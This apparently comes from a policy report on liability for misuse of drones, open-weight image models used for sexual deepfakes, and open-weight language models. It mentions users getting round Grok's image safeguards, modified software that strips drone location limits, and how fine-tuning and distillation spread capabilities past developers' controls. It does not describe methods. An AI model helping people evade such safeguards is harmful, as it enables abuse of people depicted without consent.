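Remote ID also puts duties on manufacturers. They must design each new standard Remote ID drone to resist tampering, test its broadcast before take-off, and stay on the ground if the test fails. These duties are much easier to enforce than a rule that each pilot must attach a transmitter, because a few companies make most of the drones.

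Remote ID keeps no central record. The FAA first proposed that drones also report over the internet but dropped the idea, so the broadcast is lost if nobody is listening during the flight. The controller's position is also public, and some pilots worry that angry strangers will use it to find them. A drone retailer's owner challenged Remote ID as an unlawful search, but a federal appeals court rejected his claim in 2022.

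The biggest gap is for hobbyists' drones under 250 grams, which need neither registration nor Remote ID. The exemption doesn't cover commercial flights, so an estate agent who uses the same drone to photograph a house needs both. DJI designed its popular Mini models to weigh just under the limit, and owners of these drones can switch Remote ID off, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025).

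The task force that recommended the limit in 2015 based it mainly on the chance that a falling drone would kill someone on the ground. The limit made more sense for that danger than for collisions with aircraft, because a 249-gram drone is unlikely to kill someone it falls on but can still damage an aircraft travelling at over 100 miles an hour.

### DJI's location limits

DJI introduced its first no-fly zones in 2013, though no law required it to. The zones use geofencing, in which the drone compares its GPS position with a stored map and will not take off in a restricted area or fly into one. A 2015 update added temporary restrictions, such as those around wildfires. Leswing reports that the system also let users with a legitimate reason unlock some areas by registering a phone number and credit card.

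Senator Chuck Schumer had introduced a bill that year to require geofencing in every drone sold in America, but it stalled. A lawyer quoted by Leswing thought the industry's voluntary limits might help it avoid harsher legislation. *FAA's Role and the Future of Drone Regulations* (Ricci, 2022) reports that some legal scholars later wanted geofencing to replace registration. Because Congress never made geofencing compulsory, DJI could remove it with a software update.

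On 13 January 2025, DJI replaced its no-fly zones with "enhanced warning zones", drawn from official FAA maps. A pilot who approaches one now sees an alert but can dismiss it and fly on. DJI (2025) described the change as "placing control back in the hands of the drone operators", who bear "final responsibility" under aviation rules. The FAA told reporters that it did not require manufacturers to use geofencing, according to Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories*.

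DJI also gave practical reasons. A pilot could get instant FAA approval to fly near an airport and then have to wait while DJI staff reviewed a separate application to unlock the drone. These delays were especially bad for fire and police departments. DJI's maps also differed from the FAA's in places, which confused people about where they could fly.

The company's policy chief, Adam Welsh, argued that users could disable the limits quite easily and that the system was "never going to stop a bad actor". Videomaker's *DJI explains why it dropped no-fly zones* reports that he also said French and American manufacturers had not built in no-fly zones. At least one American rival, 3D Robotics, had announced a geofencing feature in 2015, but DJI was doing more than the law required and more than most competitors did.

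Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, was unconvinced, and wrote that there was "substantial evidence" that automatic geofencing had "contributed significantly to aviation safety". He expected the change to matter most for pilots who knew little about airspace restrictions.

Schulman has the stronger argument. The FAA sorts violators into the "clueless, careless, and criminal", and Welsh's remark is only about criminals. A block stops a tourist who has never heard of restricted airspace, while a warning works only if the tourist reads it and takes it seriously. By Calabresi's test, DJI was the party that could prevent such mistakes at the lowest cost, since it could draw the map once and copy it to every drone. The block did delay legitimate pilots, but that seems a reason to unlock a drone automatically when the FAA approves a flight, not to remove the block for everyone.

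DJI said similar changes in Europe, which began in January 2024, had produced "no evidence of increased risk". It published no figures with that claim, and a year is a short time to measure rare accidents. The company also denied any political motive, which people had suspected because the announcement came ten days after the US Commerce Department took a step towards banning Chinese drones.

### The Los Angeles collision

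On 9 January 2025, four days before the change, Peter Akemann launched a DJI Mini 3 Pro from the top floor of a parking garage in Santa Monica to see whether a huge fire in nearby Pacific Palisades had destroyed a friend's house. He flew it more than a mile and a half towards the fire, until he could no longer see it. The drone hit a Super Scooper, a firefighting plane on loan from Quebec with two people on board.

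The drone made a hole about three inches by six inches in the left wing. The crew landed safely, but the plane was out of service for several days. Quebec's air service said a hit on an engine or the windshield could have brought the plane down.

The FBI could not count on Remote ID, because the drone was light enough to fly without it. Agents recovered the wreckage and planned to use it to trace the owner, the bureau's Los Angeles chief said in ABC7's *FBI working to piece together drone that damaged super scooper*. DroneDJ's *Ben Affleck questioned as FBI hunts for rogue drone pilot* describes agents and city police searching neighbourhoods for security footage. When prosecutors announced the plea deal, they did not say which clue had led them to Akemann. He admitted owning the drone only after the FBI had searched his home. His lawyer said Akemann had assumed the drone had come down by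 itself or hit a tree.

Akemann agreed within weeks to plead guilty to unsafe operation of an unmanned aircraft, a misdemeanour with a maximum of one year in prison. Prosecutors asked for 30 days. The judge gave him 14 days to deter others, and ordered him to pay a $9,500 fine and $147,000 in restitution, according to Courthouse News' *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash* (2025). The restitution covered the repairs and the rent that Los Angeles County had paid for a grounded plane. He was also sentenced to 30 days of home detention and 150 hours of community service, according to *Drone Pilot Who Crashed into L.A. Fire Bomber in January Sentenced* (Epstein, 2025).

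The pilot was legally responsible, and the courts made him pay. But that outcome depended on luck: the drone left wreckage, the case was important enough for the FBI to spend weeks on it, and Akemann, a computer game developer, could afford the bill. If the drone had missed the plane by a foot, investigators would have had nothing to examine. If it had brought the plane down, the damages would have been far more than most drone owners could pay.

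The accident is poor evidence about the value of the location limits, although many people connected it with DJI's decision. The limits were still in place on 9 January and did not prevent the collision. Moore, in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories*, writes that the plane's path appears to have stayed clear of the temporary restrictions around the fires. But the authorities said the drone was in restricted airspace, as Winton and Fry (2025) report in *Drone pilot agrees to plead guilty in collision that grounded aircraft*. If Moore is right, the software was not supposed to stop the drone; if the authorities are, either the limits failed or Akemann's drone did not have the latest map.

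Geofencing had not kept drones away from earlier fires either. The US Forest Service counted at least 20 unauthorised drone flights over or near wildfires in 2019, which forced firefighting aircraft to stop work nine times. These figures do not show how many other flights DJI's software prevented.

### What the FAA has enforced

The FAA can fine a drone pilot up to $75,000 per violation. The FAA (2026) reported 18 fines for 2025, ranging from $1,771 to $36,770, and action against eight pilots' licences. The largest fine was for flying near emergency aircraft at a wildfire. Another pilot temporarily lost his licence after his drone became entangled with a paraglider, who had to make an emergency landing.

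These numbers are small. Autonomy Global's *Certified Isn't the Same as Competent* puts the number of certified commercial pilots at between 427,000 and 460,000, so the agency suspended or revoked the licence of about one in 55,000. The agency says it receives more than 100 reports of drones near airports every month. Some of those reports are mistaken, but even if all 18 fines had come from them, that would be one fine for about every 67 reports. If every fine had matched the highest, $36,770, the average would be about $550 per report, roughly the price of a small camera drone.

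The fines were also slow to arrive. The pilot in the wildfire case flew in April 2023 and was penalized at least 20 months later. A Philadelphia pilot first faced $182,000 in proposed fines in 2020, kept flying, and was not permanently banned until February 2025, according to DroneXL (2026). In an earlier round of cases, the FAA (2024) proposed $341,413 in penalties against 27 people over about 20 months, an average of roughly $12,600 each. The amounts collected may differ from those proposed.

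According to another DroneXL article (2026), everyone fined in the 2025 cases lacked a commercial licence and had not registered the drone. The registry therefore could not have supplied their names. It is most useful for finding people who follow the rules. The FAA probably identified these operators because somebody caught them in the act or they posted the footage.

The agency used to deal with careless but cooperative pilots through "compliance actions", which meant getting them to correct the problem without a penalty. Since January 2026, its staff have had to take legal action whenever a drone endangers the public, violates restricted airspace or is used to commit another crime.

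In April the FAA added a fast-track programme called DETER (Federal Register, 2026). A first-time violator receives a letter offering a reduced fine or a shorter suspension. To accept, the pilot must respond within ten days, admit the violation and give up the right to appeal. Only individuals are eligible, and only once. The programme excludes cases involving weaponised drones, flights under the influence of alcohol or especially egregious conduct. DETER shortens the paperwork, which was a bottleneck, but it doesn't help the FAA find pilots, because the agency needs a name and address before it can send the letter.

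Prosecutors have also become more active. In Houston they charged a 26-year-old man who allegedly flew a DJI Mavic 3 into restricted airspace on the opening day of the football World Cup. He was trying to film a church, according to *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events* (Skores, 2026). DJI's old software might have stopped the flight if it had loaded the temporary restriction. In October prosecutors charged a 24-year-old with repeatedly flying a drone near two Dallas airports, and he could face eight years in prison (Rowe, *Dallas man faces 8 years in prison for unauthorized airport drone flights*, 2026).

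Companies that use drones can face larger penalties. In September, the head of the drone manufacturer Hylio said a farm-drone business in the Pacific Northwest was facing a fine of nearly $290,000 (Dorenkamp, 2026, *Ag drone boom brings increased oversight and potentially costly fines*).

American regulators have also acted against suppliers. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission proposed fines of $25,000 each for ten technology firms that had ignored its questions about sales of banned drones and other equipment (sUAS News, *'Shell game' exposed*, 2026). The ban addresses the risk of foreign surveillance and does not make a seller accountable for a customer who flies a drone into a plane.

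### Duties on the product in Europe

The European Union regulates both the operator and the drone. One regulation, in force since the end of 2020, requires operators to register and most pilots to pass an online test. The other treats drones as products, like toys or electrical goods. Since January 2024, manufacturers have had to give each new model they sell for ordinary low-risk flying a class mark from C0 to C4, based on its weight and features, and show that it meets the standard for that class. Importers and shops must check the marks, and national authorities can order a faulty drone off the market.

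European law requires the manufacturer of a C1 drone, which weighs less than 900 grams, to limit how high it can fly, build in remote identification and provide "geo-awareness", which loads official maps and warns the pilot about restricted areas. The law doesn't require the drone to stop at the boundary, so DJI could replace its blocks on entering restricted areas with warnings in Europe as well. The manufacturer is therefore responsible for telling the pilot where the limits are, and the pilot for obeying them.

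Europe has closed part of the 250-gram gap. Drones in the lightest class do not need remote identification, but the owner of one with a camera must register and put the registration number on the drone, unless it is a toy. If Akemann had lived under this rule and complied, the FBI could have identified him from the number on the wreckage. Britain lowered its threshold for registering camera drones to 100 grams in January 2026. Germany requires liability insurance for every drone, which helps victims when the pilot is known but cannot pay.

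### The American rule for flights beyond sight

The United States may soon move some duties from pilots to companies and manufacturers, at least for larger operations. Under Part 107, a pilot needs special permission to fly a drone out of sight. A proposed rule, Part 108, would make such flights routine for purposes such as deliveries and crop spraying. It would cover aircraft of up to 1,320 pounds flying no higher than 400 feet, according to Roberson, Inman and Yepez (2025) in *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*.

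Such flights are largely automated, and one employee may watch several drones at once, so it makes little sense to treat that person as the pilot. Under the proposal, the company would hold the permit and name a supervisor responsible for its operations. The manufacturer would have to declare that the aircraft met accepted safety standards and support the claim with tests. The company can invest in safety across its whole fleet, and regulators would have far fewer parties to inspect than if they checked each employee.

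Some of the burden would fall on people outside the drone business. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) explains that crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would sometimes have to give way to drones. A pilot in an old light aircraft may not see a small drone in time to avoid it. The FAA reopened public comment on this point in January 2026, and Congress's audit office later reported gaps in the FAA's planning for avoiding collisions.

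The FAA had not issued the final rule by 3 December 2026. The White House had been reviewing it since 10 July, and the legal deadline was 7 December. The agency had missed its deadline for the proposal by almost 11 months. The final rule will change little for hobbyists who fly small drones within sight.

### Armed drones in Iraq and Ukraine

Fines do not deter soldiers or terrorists. The Islamic State group, which had no air force, bought consumer drones from shops and online sellers for its war in Iraq and fitted them with mechanisms for dropping grenades. In October 2016, a drone with explosives hidden inside killed two Kurdish fighters who were examining it. During the battle for Mosul, the group's drones at times nearly halted the Iraqi advance.

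DJI responded in 2017 by adding large parts of Iraq and Syria to its no-fly zones. This let the company remotely restrict people no court could reach. But users could get around the restriction by modifying the software, skipping updates or building drones from parts, and it also grounded drones flown by journalists and aid workers.

The war in Ukraine was a far larger test of DJI's control over its drones. Both armies used them to find targets, correct artillery fire and drop small bombs. In April 2022 DJI suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine, saying it opposed any use of its products to cause harm. Both sides still got the drones through volunteers, resellers and shops in other countries, and a drone sold in Warsaw or Dubai worked just as well at the front.

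Identification also became dangerous for pilots. DJI had sold a receiver that could show where a drone's pilot was standing, and in 2022 Ukrainian officials complained that Russian forces were using the technology to target pilots. Russian programmers have since distributed modified software to thousands of users that switches off the broadcasts and removes the location limits.

Governments have tried to control parts as well. Since September 2023, China has required export licences for certain drone engines, infrared cameras and other equipment, and it forbids sellers to export civilian drones they know are for military use. Western sanctions cover many of the electronic components found in Russian drones. Such controls raise prices and cause delays. They are least effective against the cheapest weapons, because workshops build small attack drones from motors, cameras and radio parts that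 hobbyists also buy. Ukraine alone made more than a million drones in 2024.

### Stopping a drone without finding the pilot

In December 2018, reports of drones closed London's Gatwick airport for more than a day and disrupted the travel of about 140,000 people. Police never found a culprit, so nobody was penalised for flying a drone there. They arrested a local couple who had nothing to do with it and later paid them £200,000. The airport had no reliable way to detect a drone or bring it down.

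Sensors can now find a drone by its radio signals, by radar or by sight. An operator can then jam its radio link, take control of it or catch it in a net, all without knowing who the pilot is. But American law treats a drone as an aircraft, so a stadium owner who shoots one down commits a federal crime. Private jamming is also illegal, because it can disrupt other communications.

Only a few federal departments could use these methods until December 2025, when Congress extended the power to state and local police who complete federal training. Authorities seized more than 500 drones in about the first three weeks of the World Cup, according to Scripps News' *Drone crackdown* (2026). That is over 25 times the number of fines the FAA reported for all of 2025. A seizure stops the flight, and losing the drone is a substantial penalty for many hobbyists.

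In January 2026 the FAA banned drones within 3,000 feet of immigration agents' vehicles. Many of the vehicles were unmarked, so a pilot could break the rule with no way of knowing it. The Minnesota journalist Rob Levine stopped flying and sued. 404 Media's *FAA Scraps Civil and Criminal Penalties for Flying Drones Near ICE Vehicles* reports that the FAA then dropped the ban and its penalties. In the replacement notice, however, the FAA warns that agencies may still seize or destroy a drone they judge to be a threat, which they can do before any court has looked at the facts.

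Physical defences protect only the places that have them, and attackers adapt. Both armies in Ukraine now control some drones through a thin fibre-optic cable that unwinds for miles behind the drone, so there is no radio signal for a sensor to detect or a jammer to block.

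## Image models adapted to make sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes are realistic fake pictures that show an identifiable person naked or having sex. They are the first large test of who answers for harm done with open-weight AI. Stability AI published the image model Stable Diffusion in 2022, and other people soon adapted it to make such pictures of real women. Since then, American authorities have won penalties from a website operator, prosecuted users and required platforms to remove images. Payment companies have pushed the best-known marketplace for adapted models into changing its rules. The developers of the original models have come under pressure to build in safeguards, but no court is known to have held one liable for a deepfake made with a modified copy.

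### From a published model to a consumer service

Image models are trained on large collections of captioned pictures. Early versions of Stable Diffusion could generate naked bodies because their training pictures included some, but they could not generate a likeness of a private individual who wasn't in those pictures. People who modified the models added that ability with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes little computing power. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers, which are stored in a separate file. Anyone who has the base model can load the file and generate pictures of that person in many different scenes. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that some creators needed only about 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer.

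"Nudify" websites and apps require no skill from the customer, because the operator runs the model. The customer uploads a photograph of a clothed person, often pays a fee, and gets back a fake nude. If the operator built the service on an open-weight model, that model's developer cannot see the photograph or refuse the request.

Stability AI is the developer here, the hobbyist who trains an add-on file is a modifier, the marketplace and the website are suppliers, and the customer is the deployer.

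### 34,439 models of real people

Hawkins and colleagues, at the Oxford Internet Institute, counted add-on files and other model variants on Civitai and Hugging Face, two sites that host models for download. They first counted the Civitai models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", after checking that the tag nearly always meant photorealistic images of a real person. There were 34,439, and users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Some of the people depicted were hardly celebrities, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

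The researchers then hand-labelled 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer open-weight model from Black Forest Labs. About 2,080 were designed to depict identifiable people, 96% of them women. Civitai hosted about 1,880 of these variants and Hugging Face fewer than 200. Uploads to Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December.

These figures measure the supply of models better than the harm done with them. The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, and nobody records what people make on their own computers. People can also use a model of an actress to make images that aren't sexual. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" and far fewer "nude", but Civitai banned sexual images of real people, so they had a reason to avoid explicit labels.

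Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded a celebrity model, and 1,397 of them had uploaded just one. The other 1,407 had uploaded 96% of the models, including 975 from a single account. Civitai could have closed those accounts far more easily than police could have traced the people behind 15 million downloads, although the uploaders could have opened new accounts.

Users had tipped the creators about $1,500, an average of four cents per model. Most of the creators were evidently not motivated by money, so taking away their profits would not deter them. Few are likely to have the assets to compensate many victims.

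### Suing the websites

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudify websites in August 2024, after the sites had received more than 200 million visits in six months. The complaint alleged that their "primary purpose" was to create fake nudes of women and girls without consent, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *San Francisco sues popular AI sites to “undress,” “nudify” women & girls* (2024). The allegation resembles the test American law applies to spyware, and the sites' advertising made that test easier to meet. One site suggested that users get a woman's nudes from it instead of wasting time taking her on dates.

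A victim would have struggled to bring this case, because victims usually don't know whom to sue. The images carry no marks showing which website made them, Chiu's deputy explained in the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024). The city could sue over the business as a whole without tracing any particular picture.

The first settlement came in June 2025. Briver, which had allegedly run two of the sites, accepted a permanent ban on operating such websites and agreed to pay $100,000 in civil penalties, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). The money went to the city attorney's office, not to the women in the pictures. If Briver's sites drew an average share of the traffic, the penalty was about 0.4 cents for each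 visit they received over six months.

Richard Tang, the developer of a nudify tool called Deepnude, at first refused to stop but later also settled. Particle.news' *San Francisco Wins Settlement in AI Deepfake Porn Lawsuit* reports that he argued the tool was protected speech and invoked Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

According to Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, the city had served eight defendants by February 2026 and was still trying to serve another. It expected default judgments against at least three that had not defended themselves. Eleven of the original sites had shut down, "at least in California", but some of the sites had only blocked Californian visitors. Although a default judgment is easy to win, it is hard to collect from a company that never appeared in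 court.

### Advertisements for nudify apps

The nudify service CrushAI found many customers through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. One count found more than 8,000 of these advertisements in the first two weeks of 2025. In June of that year Meta, which owns both platforms, filed a suit in Hong Kong to stop the company behind CrushAI from advertising on them. Meta said the company had repeatedly evaded its checks on advertisements.

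Like WhatsApp in its case against NSO, Meta sued as a platform whose rules the defendant had broken. The people whose pictures customers had altered were not part of the case. Meta had also sold the advertisements, which it could have refused without a court order. Stricter checks on new advertisers would also have covered CrushAI's competitors.

### Prosecuting users

The Take It Down Act, a federal law enacted in May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. In April 2026 a man in Ohio became the first person convicted under the Act when he pleaded guilty, and he also admitted cyberstalking. Someone who harasses people he knows is much easier to identify than someone who posts a picture once from an anonymous account.

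American law criminalises publishing a sexual deepfake, but not creating one. Since February 2026, it has been an offence in England and Wales to create such an image of an adult or ask someone else to. South Korea punishes creation with up to seven years in prison, and possession or viewing with up to three, according to *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly (Bailie, 2026). Laws against creation also cover people who keep the images to themselves, but the police will rarely hear about those cases.

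The number of offenders is a bigger obstacle. Mantzarlis cites a UNICEF survey in which 1.2 million children across 11 countries said someone had targeted them with a deepfake nude. Police could investigate only a small share of these cases, and a prison sentence would often be the wrong response when the culprit is a classmate.

### The duty to remove images

Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act has also required platforms to remove an intimate image, and known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) puts the maximum civil penalty at $53,088 per violation. Britain has also adopted a 48-hour limit and requires platforms to prevent people from uploading the image again, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026).

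This duty helps a victim even if no one identifies who made the picture. But she must find the picture and report it to a company that responds. In September the FTC was still asking people to report platforms that had missed the deadline (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

The FTC has tried to use the removal duty against companies that offer nudify services. It sent letters warning 12 of them that they appeared to be breaking the law because they gave victims no way to request removal. A company could fix that violation by adding a form to its website and still produce the images. In the letters, the FTC also mentioned its general powers against unfair practices, which may be more useful against the service itself.

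### Civitai and its payment processors

Before 2025, Civitai banned suggestive images of real people but not models that could generate them, so users could upload a model of an actress as long as the sample pictures showed her clothed. Hugging Face forbade depicting people without their consent, but it seemed to enforce this mainly when someone complained. Hawkins and colleagues recommend that both sites require evidence of consent before hosting a model of a real person.

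Civitai could enforce a rule when it chose to. It banned photorealistic models of children, and the researchers found none. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images.

Payment companies caused the larger change. In May 2025 Civitai's card processor stopped serving it because of its explicit content. The site then banned models of real people and told users that the specialist payment firms it hoped to work with required the ban. No regulator had fined Civitai, and no victim had won a judgment against it. Payment processors have strong leverage over a marketplace that depends on card payments, because it can lose most of its income in a day if they drop it.

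Two months after the ban, 404 Media reported that users had copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. That would be about one in seven of the models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai, and people may have many more on their own computers. Hugging Face earns money from businesses, so it was less exposed to the same pressure.

People can also avoid a marketplace's rules by sharing models in private groups. For *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 hobbyists who adapt image models, most of them for harmless subjects such as anime characters. Twelve had shared models in private groups on the chat service Discord. Interviewees generally supported rules against explicit harm, but they had no clear way to verify that a model was safe and were unsure how responsibility was divided between them and the developers of the base models.

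It is also reasonable to object to letting payment firms make these decisions, because they hold no hearings and, if worried about their reputations, may cut off lawful adult material along with abuse. Civitai's processor, for example, objected to explicit AI content in general, not only to pictures of people who had not consented.

### What the base-model developers could do

The main demand on developers has been to filter their training data. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford identified more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, the public collection of image links from which Stability AI had drawn its training data. Campaigners want developers to remove such images. They also want developers to keep pictures of children and adult pornography out of the same training set, because a model trained on both can combine them.

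Stability AI filtered out most explicit images when it trained Stable Diffusion 2 in late 2022. Many users disliked the results and kept using version 1.5, which the company could not recall. Hawkins and colleagues found that people were still downloading version 1.5 from Hugging Face more than three million times a month about two years later.

Modifiers can also teach a filtered model the material that was removed from its training data. This takes more work than adding one person's face, so filtering still makes abuse harder. But once one modifier has done the work and shared the file, everyone else can use it. Filtering is therefore most valuable before a model's first release. At that point the developer is what Calabresi called the "cheapest cost avoider", because nobody else controls the training data. Once modifiers are sharing models of named people, the marketplace can act at lower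 cost than the developer.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, makes developers partly responsible for sexual deepfakes. A provider may not put an AI system on the market if it is intended to make them. The ban also covers a general system if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent them. The regulation's preamble lists "data cleaning" among the possible measures. Deployers break the rule only if they use a system for the purpose of making such images.

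It is much less clear how the ban applies to an open-weight model that someone else has modified. Under the preamble, providers should anticipate people getting around their safeguards "without significant technical modification". A developer could argue that fine-tuning is a significant modification, but someone who only loads a finished add-on file has done very little. The preamble also takes open-source release into account when describing what a provider must do about misuse discovered later. The ban has applied only since 2 December 2026, and the European Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

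### Grok

In January 2026 regulators faced a similar harm from a very different supply chain. Users of the social network X had begun asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs, which it did, posting the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. Elon Musk's company xAI had developed the model, ran it on its own servers and owned the network where the pictures appeared.

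Regulators knew at once whom to contact. According to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and the European Commission and three British and Irish regulators opened formal investigations. Within about two weeks of the surge, and before any of these investigations had finished, X limited image generation to paying users and then announced a block on editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. One change to a central service like Grok could affect every user, which was never possible with Stable Diffusion.

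A closed model is not necessarily safer than an open one. Grok's reach on X let the abuse grow faster than it could have if each user had to find and run a model. But because Grok was closed, one company could limit the damage once it had a reason to.

xAI has since also tried to hold its users responsible by suing people who it says got around Grok's safeguards, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). It can do this because those people used its service and accepted its terms. The developer of a downloaded model would often have no record of who was using it.

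### Banning the tool

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* made it a crime in Britain to make, adapt or supply a tool for creating fake intimate images. The ban took effect on 29 June and carries a maximum sentence of three years in prison. It covers programs, electronic files and services, so it can apply to an add-on file as well as a website. Prosecutors don't have to find a victim or a finished image, so they avoid the tracing problem that kept victims from suing the websites.

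The offence depends on whether a reasonable person would think that the defendant made or supplied the tool for this use. Defendants have a defence if they prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent its use without consent. Internet hosts are not liable for a tool that a user uploads if they did not know about it and remove it promptly once they do. Directors who consented to the offence can be personally guilty.

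These tests are easy to apply to a nudify app but harder to apply to a general image model. The developer of a general model can say that it supplied the model for illustration or design and filtered the training data. Someone who modifies the model to add a real woman's likeness and advertises the result as explicit can't make that argument. The offence covers acts committed abroad only if British nationals or companies commit them, which excludes many of the operators. The Home Office published its guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), only in October, so there has been little time for prosecutions.

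Britain has created a separate offence for tools that generate images of child sexual abuse. It also covers possessing such a tool and carries up to five years in prison, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. Ministers had not brought it into force by August.

Minnesota's ban is broader, and xAI has challenged it in court. The law took effect on 1 August 2026 and prohibits website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts that the original photograph did not show. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* gives the penalty as $500,000 per violation. xAI argues that the law restricts speech based on its content and covers too much speech. In September, a judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue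 and had not shown irreparable harm. A federal appeals court suspended it on 2 October while the case continues.

Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, objects to the law on free-speech grounds. He thinks people should shun both Musk and nudify apps, but he calls the law "ridiculously overbroad" and fears that it lets Musk pose as a martyr. By contrast, a group of internet safety organisations called in February for a complete ban on nudify tools, which in their view serve "no good purpose". One of them, the child-protection group Thorn, said it rarely asks for an outright ban on any technology.

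The two positions are fairly close, because the safety groups are describing single-purpose apps and the free-speech worry is mostly about general tools. A ban on single-purpose apps would have almost no effect on legitimate users. A ban on every tool that could produce such an image might cover most capable image editors, unless it had exceptions and a defence for suppliers that take precautions. The EU's version exempts images made with the person's explicit consent, non-realistic art and some medical uses. These exceptions make the ban easier to defend, but a nudify site could claim that one of them applies to it.

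### Whether supply fell

No survey has tracked the number of nudify services or fake images consistently enough to show a trend. The 16 sites in San Francisco's lawsuit together averaged about 33 million visits a month in early 2024. A year later, the publication Indicator estimated that 85 such sites had about 18.5 million visitors a month. Because one visitor can make several visits, the lower second figure does not necessarily mean that use had fallen.

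MrDeepFakes, the best-known site for deepfake pornography, shut down permanently in May 2025 after a service provider it depended on withdrew. As with Civitai's change of rules, the cause was an intermediary's action, not a judgment against the site.

For the October 2026 audit *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to deepfake pornography, including about one in six of the women, but found manipulated sexual images online for only eight members, all women. They found 22 members on "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudify tool beside the politician's biography or portrait. These pages make new fake images easier to produce, but a removal duty may not apply to them because they don't need to host any such images.

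Shultz and colleagues want the EU to extend its ban to gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models, and to impose duties on app stores, payment providers, hosts and domain registrars. They also found that search engines still listed pages naming 26 members, even though the websites had been taken down. They recommend that search engines remove every result for a domain once the authorities seize it.

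## How advanced AI models reach small deployers

Language models, which power chatbots and coding assistants, reach small deployers much as image models do, through published weights that others run or adapt cheaply. By mid-2026 the best open-weight models were only about four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. That autumn an attacker, possibly one person, used open-weight models in a series of break-ins at South Korean banks.

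### From published weights to an adapted model

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns tokens into numbers, multiplies them by its weights in one layer after another, and produces a probability for each possible next token. Training starts from random weights. The model predicts the next token in a piece of text, and the training software adjusts each weight slightly to make the correct token more likely. After trillions of tokens, the weights encode a great deal of grammar, facts and programming. The developer then trains the model further to follow instructions, work through problems and refuse dangerous requests.

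The finished weights are a set of files. The developer of a closed model keeps them on its own servers, so a customer sends in a question and gets back only the answer. The developer of an open-weight model posts the files on a site such as Hugging Face, and users run them with free software, without further contact with the developer.

Fine-tuning works like the original training, but it starts from the finished weights and needs far less text. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, and a shop wants the model to answer customers in a particular style. The shop prepares 10,000 sample conversations of 500 tokens each and trains the model on them three times. That makes 15 million tokens, a millionth of the original amount. Computing costs are roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so if the original training cost $5 million, the shop would pay about $5. Overheads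 would raise the bill, but writing the sample conversations would probably still cost more than the computing.

Memory is a bigger obstacle, because the software has to keep several extra numbers for every weight it adjusts. LoRA, the method hobbyists use on image models, avoids most of this. A table of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves that table unchanged and trains two thin tables, one of 4,096 by 8 and one of 8 by 4,096, whose product it adds to the original. Together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many.

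A small training job like the shop's mostly changes how a model uses abilities it already has. Further training on a larger scale can add a lot more. The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier. It attributed all the improvement to additional training, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The weights of GLM-5.2 were already public, so another company with enough money and expertise could have tried the same. A test on the day of release therefore can't show everything a model will be able to do after others train it further.

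### Other ways capability spreads

Cheaper computing lets people with ordinary equipment run powerful models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with the best models of any size within a year (*Open-weight models*).

Developers can also train a smaller model on a larger one's answers, which is called distillation. This doesn't require the larger model's weights, so a company that keeps its weights secret can still lose some of its advantage. In a November report, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party write that federal investigations found major Chinese developers distilling American models through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. If those developers then publish the smaller models' weights,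 anyone can use abilities that an American company meant to offer only to account holders bound by its rules.

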